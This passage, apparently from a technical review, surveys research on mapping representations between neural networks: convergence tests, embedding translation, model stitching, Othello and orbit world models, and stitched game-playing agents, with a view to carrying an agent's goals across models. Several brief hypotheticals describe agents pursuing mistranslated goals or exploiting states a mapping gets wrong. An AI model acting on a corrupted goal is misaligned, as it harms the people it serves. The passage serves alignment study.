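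The formal test compares two known concepts with a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network. Let *Z* be the similarity between the two concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to the feature. All three range from −1 to 1. The concepts are *frustrated* if *Z* and *S*₁*S*₂ have opposite signs. For instance, a vault owner may think that "sparkles" and "sells for a high price" go together. A machine feature for glass copies would have a positive similarity to the first and a negative similarity to the second, which could alert her to fakes.

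Ordinary geometric similarity did not work well, so Parisini and colleagues give more weight to directions that affect a classifier's prediction, especially when the classifier is unsure. This requires a nonlinear classifier. A linear one is sensitive to the same single direction everywhere, so every similarity would be 1 or −1, and *Z* would always have the same sign as *S*₁*S*₂.

In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, the weighted measure was higher for the round Earth (*p* = 0.005), while the ordinary measure showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.12). A second test used 600 artificial datasets. Frustration made a model that reasoned only through the known concepts less accurate, but an unrestricted model did about equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them. The restricted model did worse because it lacked a concept it needed, not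 because the task had become harder.

They then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. In the headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but emotional intensity goes with both. In each task, adding the missing third concept reduced the frustration between the other two. The evidence is modest (*p* = 0.0488 from ten splits of the data), and the researchers had chosen the missing concept in advance. Someone who did not know that concept would have only a machine feature to interpret.

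A missing concept can also matter without causing frustration. In the flat-Earth simulation, whether a hidden treasure is within reach depends partly on depth, which is unrelated to either of the traveller's distances. Her concepts remain consistent, but she can still dig in the wrong place.

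## How well do learned mappings work on trained networks?

Mapping one network's model onto another's would be easiest if both had learned almost the same model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The identifiability theorems guarantee such agreement only under strict assumptions, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary networks converge.

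### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network represents each image as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, the researchers found the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. This overlap was larger for more capable language models.

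Large networks can score well on such comparisons by luck, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of points give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the length of the lists. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of luck by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. They then rescaled the real scores so that anything luck could explain counted as zero.

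They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. A common measure of how well the whole arrangements matched had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between small and large scales. The researchers linked all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of connections, then counted the connections that two networks had in common. This count measures large-scale structure without comparing distances. The overlap generally grew with the networks' capability, even after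 a correction for chance. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened at both scales.

The agreement between images and text is also coarse. In a pool of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the pool, and two networks may share a poor match because the pool contains nothing better. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With more cars in the pool, for example, a vision network's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger pools, so the measure itself does not explain the drop.

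Koepke and colleagues wrote descriptions of up to 500 words for each image, but agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, this agreement reached only 51% to 58% of that between two vision networks. It also levelled off for recent language models, even as those models did better on reasoning tests.

From this evidence, we can expect two networks to both separate cars from dogs. We have much less reason to expect them to separate a diamond from a good glass copy in the same way, since these would be close neighbours in both representations. A goal that weighs one quantity against another may also depend on distances, where the networks agree least.

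A high similarity score also doesn't establish what a representation is about. If a pattern of activity occurs for both diamonds and convincing fakes, correlations can't show whether it represents "diamond" or "diamond or fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the *disjunction problem*. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

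### Translating between text embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues built a mapping between networks in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which computing a similarity score doesn't require. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one network's embeddings into another's without being told which embeddings come from the same text. They trained it on a million passages for each network, with no passage in both sets.

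Each network gets one adapter that converts its embeddings into a shared space and another that converts them back. Training has four aims:

1. An embedding should survive a trip into the shared space and back.
2. It should survive translation into the other network's space and back.
3. Two texts that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.
4. A separate network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.

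This method is close to de Blanc's approach of comparing structure and checking that mapping there and back recovers the original. It needs all its parts. For one pair of networks, the translation was closest to the correct text's embedding 91% of the time, but almost never when Jha and colleagues dropped the third aim. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

They tested the translations on new Wikipedia-based texts, on tweets and on medical records. *Cosine similarity* measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. The table averages the 14 translations between networks built on different base models. (Networks built on the same base model often matched without any translation.)

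| Test texts | Candidates | Cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 8,192 | 0.81 | 95% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.78 | 92% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.76 | 21% |

On medical records, the mapping usually failed to identify the right text, although cosine similarity was almost the same as on Wikipedia texts. The contrast was greatest for translations from a network called GTR to one called E5, where cosine similarity went from 0.83 on the Wikipedia texts to 0.82 on the medical records, while the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. An older matching method also scored 0.83 for this pair on the Wikipedia texts, though it almost never found the right text. E5's embeddings must therefore point in such similar directions that even wrong matches have high cosine similarity.

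Translations between two networks with the same base model matched all the records correctly, so the records were distinguishable. The mapping had probably learned to preserve the distinctions that matter in Wikipedia but not those that matter in medicine.

Jha and colleagues also used the translated embeddings to guess each patient's conditions from a list of 2,673 descriptions. At least one of ten guesses was right for 9% to 36% of records, depending on the pair of networks (again with different base models), compared with 76% to 100% for untranslated embeddings. For some pairs, they recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

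They present these results as a privacy risk, and partial success is enough for that, because someone who steals a database gains from every correct guess and loses little from the wrong ones. The same success rate would be too low for translating an agent's goals, because an agent that acts on a mistranslated goal may do serious harm.

Translation was also worse when one network had learned partly from images. Translations from text networks into the space of CLIP, which was trained on images and text, ranked the correct text first in at most 35% of cases. Translations from CLIP into the spaces of text networks did so in at most 72% of cases, and some pairs failed almost completely. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same task with linear maps, which are simpler.

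### Stitching together networks that represent different things

In *model stitching*, researchers train a simple map to connect the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver), then test how well the combined network performs. If it performs as well as the receiver alone, they have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that a learned map from one network (the sender) to another (the receiver) can give perfect accuracy even when the two were trained to recognise different things. One of the receivers recognised handwritten digits in greyscale images with 99.0% accuracy, while the sender had learned only to tell plain coloured squares apart. The researchers trained the map so that each colour led the receiver to name a particular digit. The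 combined network named the assigned digit 100% of the time, although none of the coloured images contained a digit.

Larger networks gave similar results. The table compares the receiver's accuracy on its own task with the stitched network's best accuracy on the sender's inputs.

| Sender's inputs | Receiver's own task | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | Recognising birdsong | 78.0% | 88.4% |
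| Random noise in clusters | Recognising photographs | 76.1% | 100% |
| Photographs with misleading textures | Recognising ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 49.2% |

Smith and colleagues generated the noise without a network, by choosing a random point for each class and scattering examples around it. They think stitching works whenever the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, because a simple map can then send each cluster to whichever class the researcher wants. Accuracy fell as they scattered the examples more widely. The failure in the last row may also reflect poor separation, since the sender was not very accurate at its own task.

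In another experiment, a digit network was stitched to itself so that it labeled every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. The later layers passed this test too. An agent with the goal of collecting 8s would then collect 7s, and the usual stitching score would not reveal the error.

The maps here were close to linear but, as with parasite features, their simplicity did not prevent the problem, which came from training the maps to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours training them to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input. This would rule out the shifted digits, because a 7 would have to produce its usual activations in the receiver.

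However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the receiver's later layers. The paper instead trains the map to imitate what happens in those layers. It attributes the misleading results to not checking which input changes leave each network unaffected. For example, if every 7 in the test images is red, the test can't show whether a network is recognising the 7 by its shape or just detecting red, but a green 7 would reveal the difference.

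*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a random network as a control here too. It also proves a bound on the error after stitching that depends on how similar the two representations are.

### Reading the board in an Othello network

When researchers compare two networks, they may not know what either one represents. Board games avoid this problem because the state of the board is known exactly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to produce legal Othello moves from sequences of earlier moves, without being given any description of the board.

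The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this better than linear ones, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

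The difference follows from simple algebra. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The piece is black when *mt* = 1 and white when *mt* = −1.

| Piece | Player to move | *m* | *t* | *mt* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
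| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can reproduce their product. If the four cases are equally common, neither *m* nor *t* alone gives any information about the colour. The XNOR gate in the pair-comparison circuit computes the same function. So the network's code was simple, but the researchers had asked about it in the wrong terms. A linear map could carry over the goal "have many of my pieces on the board", but "have many black pieces" would need a nonlinear one.

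The 2023 study also showed that adding and subtracting directions in the network's activations could accurately control its moves. As we saw with the two circuits, this kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Matching the models' features to the board without supervision reached up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

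But a network can represent the board and still not rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test for this. They assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a small sample, and check its answers on other sequences of moves. If the network relies on the board, sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and those that lead to different boards should often get different answers. They repeat this with many random labellings.

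In Othello, the networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the board position. Two boards can allow the same moves but have different numbers of black pieces. If an agent learned a goal about pieces from a few examples, it might treat those boards as equally good, even though a linear probe could tell them apart from the network's activations.

### Orbits without forces

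Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn only to predict them, as Kepler did, or would also learn Newton's law.

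A transformer was trained on the coordinates of simulated planets, recorded at regular intervals as they moved around suns under Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. It was then trained further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point.

The network predicted the remaining forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions across many solar systems, the result looked nothing like Newton's law. They also got different formulas for different parts of the data. The network seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting positions.

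Part of this test may require information that the orbits don't contain. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on its mass. A network that couldn't work out the masses would get the size of the forces wrong. But the tested network also didn't learn that force falls with the square of the distance, which it could have learned without knowing the masses.

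Lack of data is an unlikely explanation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens. It investigates which *inductive biases* (tendencies to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another) were missing.

This result is relevant to Christiano's expectation that a goal could be reattached to a new model largely through ordinary learning. The network predicted the observables well and received correct labels for the concept, but it generalized the concept wrongly. The network was small and had seen only coordinates, so a system with broader training might do better. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks with better results on their test adapted better to new tasks that depended on the true state.

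### Joining one agent's eyes to another's controls

None of these networks was trained to pursue a goal in an environment. The closest direct test of whether goal-directed behaviour survives a mapping used agents that learned to play simple video games. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split each agent into an *encoder*, which turns images into a list of numbers, and a *controller*, which uses the list to choose actions.

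In CarRacing, an agent sees a track from above and earns rewards for progress. The researchers trained separate agents on tracks with green, red and blue grass. They could then join the encoder from a red-grass agent to the controller from a green-grass agent and test the combination on red grass. The controller had never received input from that encoder, so they needed a mapping between the lists of numbers that the two agents' encoders produce.

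They used an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. They fitted it to pairs of images of the same situation in two colours, made either by recolouring an image or by replaying the same actions on the same track. They did not train the joined agent further. The method is much like de Blanc's *U*(φ(*s*)), with a controller in place of the utility function. The map translates the new encoder's states into the old encoder's terms, and the controller processes them as before.

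The scores for the unjoined CarRacing agents come from *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group. The two papers report identical scores for agents joined without a mapping, so they probably used the same agents. The table gives average returns.

| Test | Joined without a mapping | Joined with the mapping | Unjoined agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, different grass colours | 93 | 819 | 845 |
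| CarRacing, encoder for a distant camera | 73 | 718 | 872 |
| CarRacing, controller for slow driving | 109 | 778 | 996 |
| LunarLander, same gravity | −413 | 28 | 207 |

With different grass colours, the joined agents kept 97% of the return. This meets the standard of a small loss, at least on average over ten tracks. This result doesn't show that the joined agents ranked actions as the originals did, because different ways of driving can earn similar returns.

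The slow-driving test comes closer to transferring a goal. Its controllers had learned to avoid a penalty for driving too fast, while its encoders came from agents trained without that penalty. The joined agents kept 78% of the return, but results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 319 points.

The mapping worked much worse in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. It was a large improvement on joining the parts directly, but the joined agents still earned far less than the originals. When the controller came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, the average return was −223 with the mapping and −274 without it.

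Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is sensitive to small errors in the mapping because a slight deviation can cause a crash. Matched images had very similar representations after mapping in both games, but, as with the medical records, a high similarity score did not guarantee that the mapping was good enough to use.

Their earlier method, R3L, describes each image by its similarity to a set of reference images and trains every controller to use those descriptions. Joined agents then scored an average of 792 with different grass colours, but only 268 to 564 on the slow-driving task with the normal camera. Unjoined R3L agents scored only 624 on that task, so the mapping was not the only cause of the low scores. The researchers could not train R3L agents for LunarLander.

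A mapping between actions can also lose part of a goal. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) considers agents that group actions by their outcomes. If two actions lead to the same next state, the mapping may merge them even if one earns more reward. For instance, a robot meant to save electricity might no longer distinguish an efficient movement from a wasteful one. The paper proves that the best policy carries over if, among other conditions, the reward depends only on the states before and after the action, which is the merging condition applied to actions.

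### What the experiments did not test

In the joined-agent experiments, no controller was trained to maximize return through the mapping. The controllers kept the policies they had learned with their original encoders, so training had not pushed them toward states that the mapping mistranslated. An agent that searches or keeps learning might find such states, as in the example with one fake among 1,000 states. The LunarLander results show that a mapping can fail even without such an agent. The CarRacing results were good, but they don't establish that the mapping would still work with one.

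The paired images also came mostly from situations a trained agent normally visits. Ricciardi and colleagues assume these roughly cover what the encoder can represent, and say more exploration might help. They tested on different tracks, but not in situations unlike anything in the pairs. A controller that found a new strategy could easily reach such situations.

Finally, they knew which images to pair because they had changed the colours themselves or could replay the same actions. They warn that pairing is harder in highly random environments, and that an affine map may not be enough when the tasks or observations differ greatly. An agent that replaces classical physics with quantum physics has no recoloured observations to pair. It could pair its two models' descriptions of the same thermometer reading, but such pairs would cover only situations that both models describe correctly.
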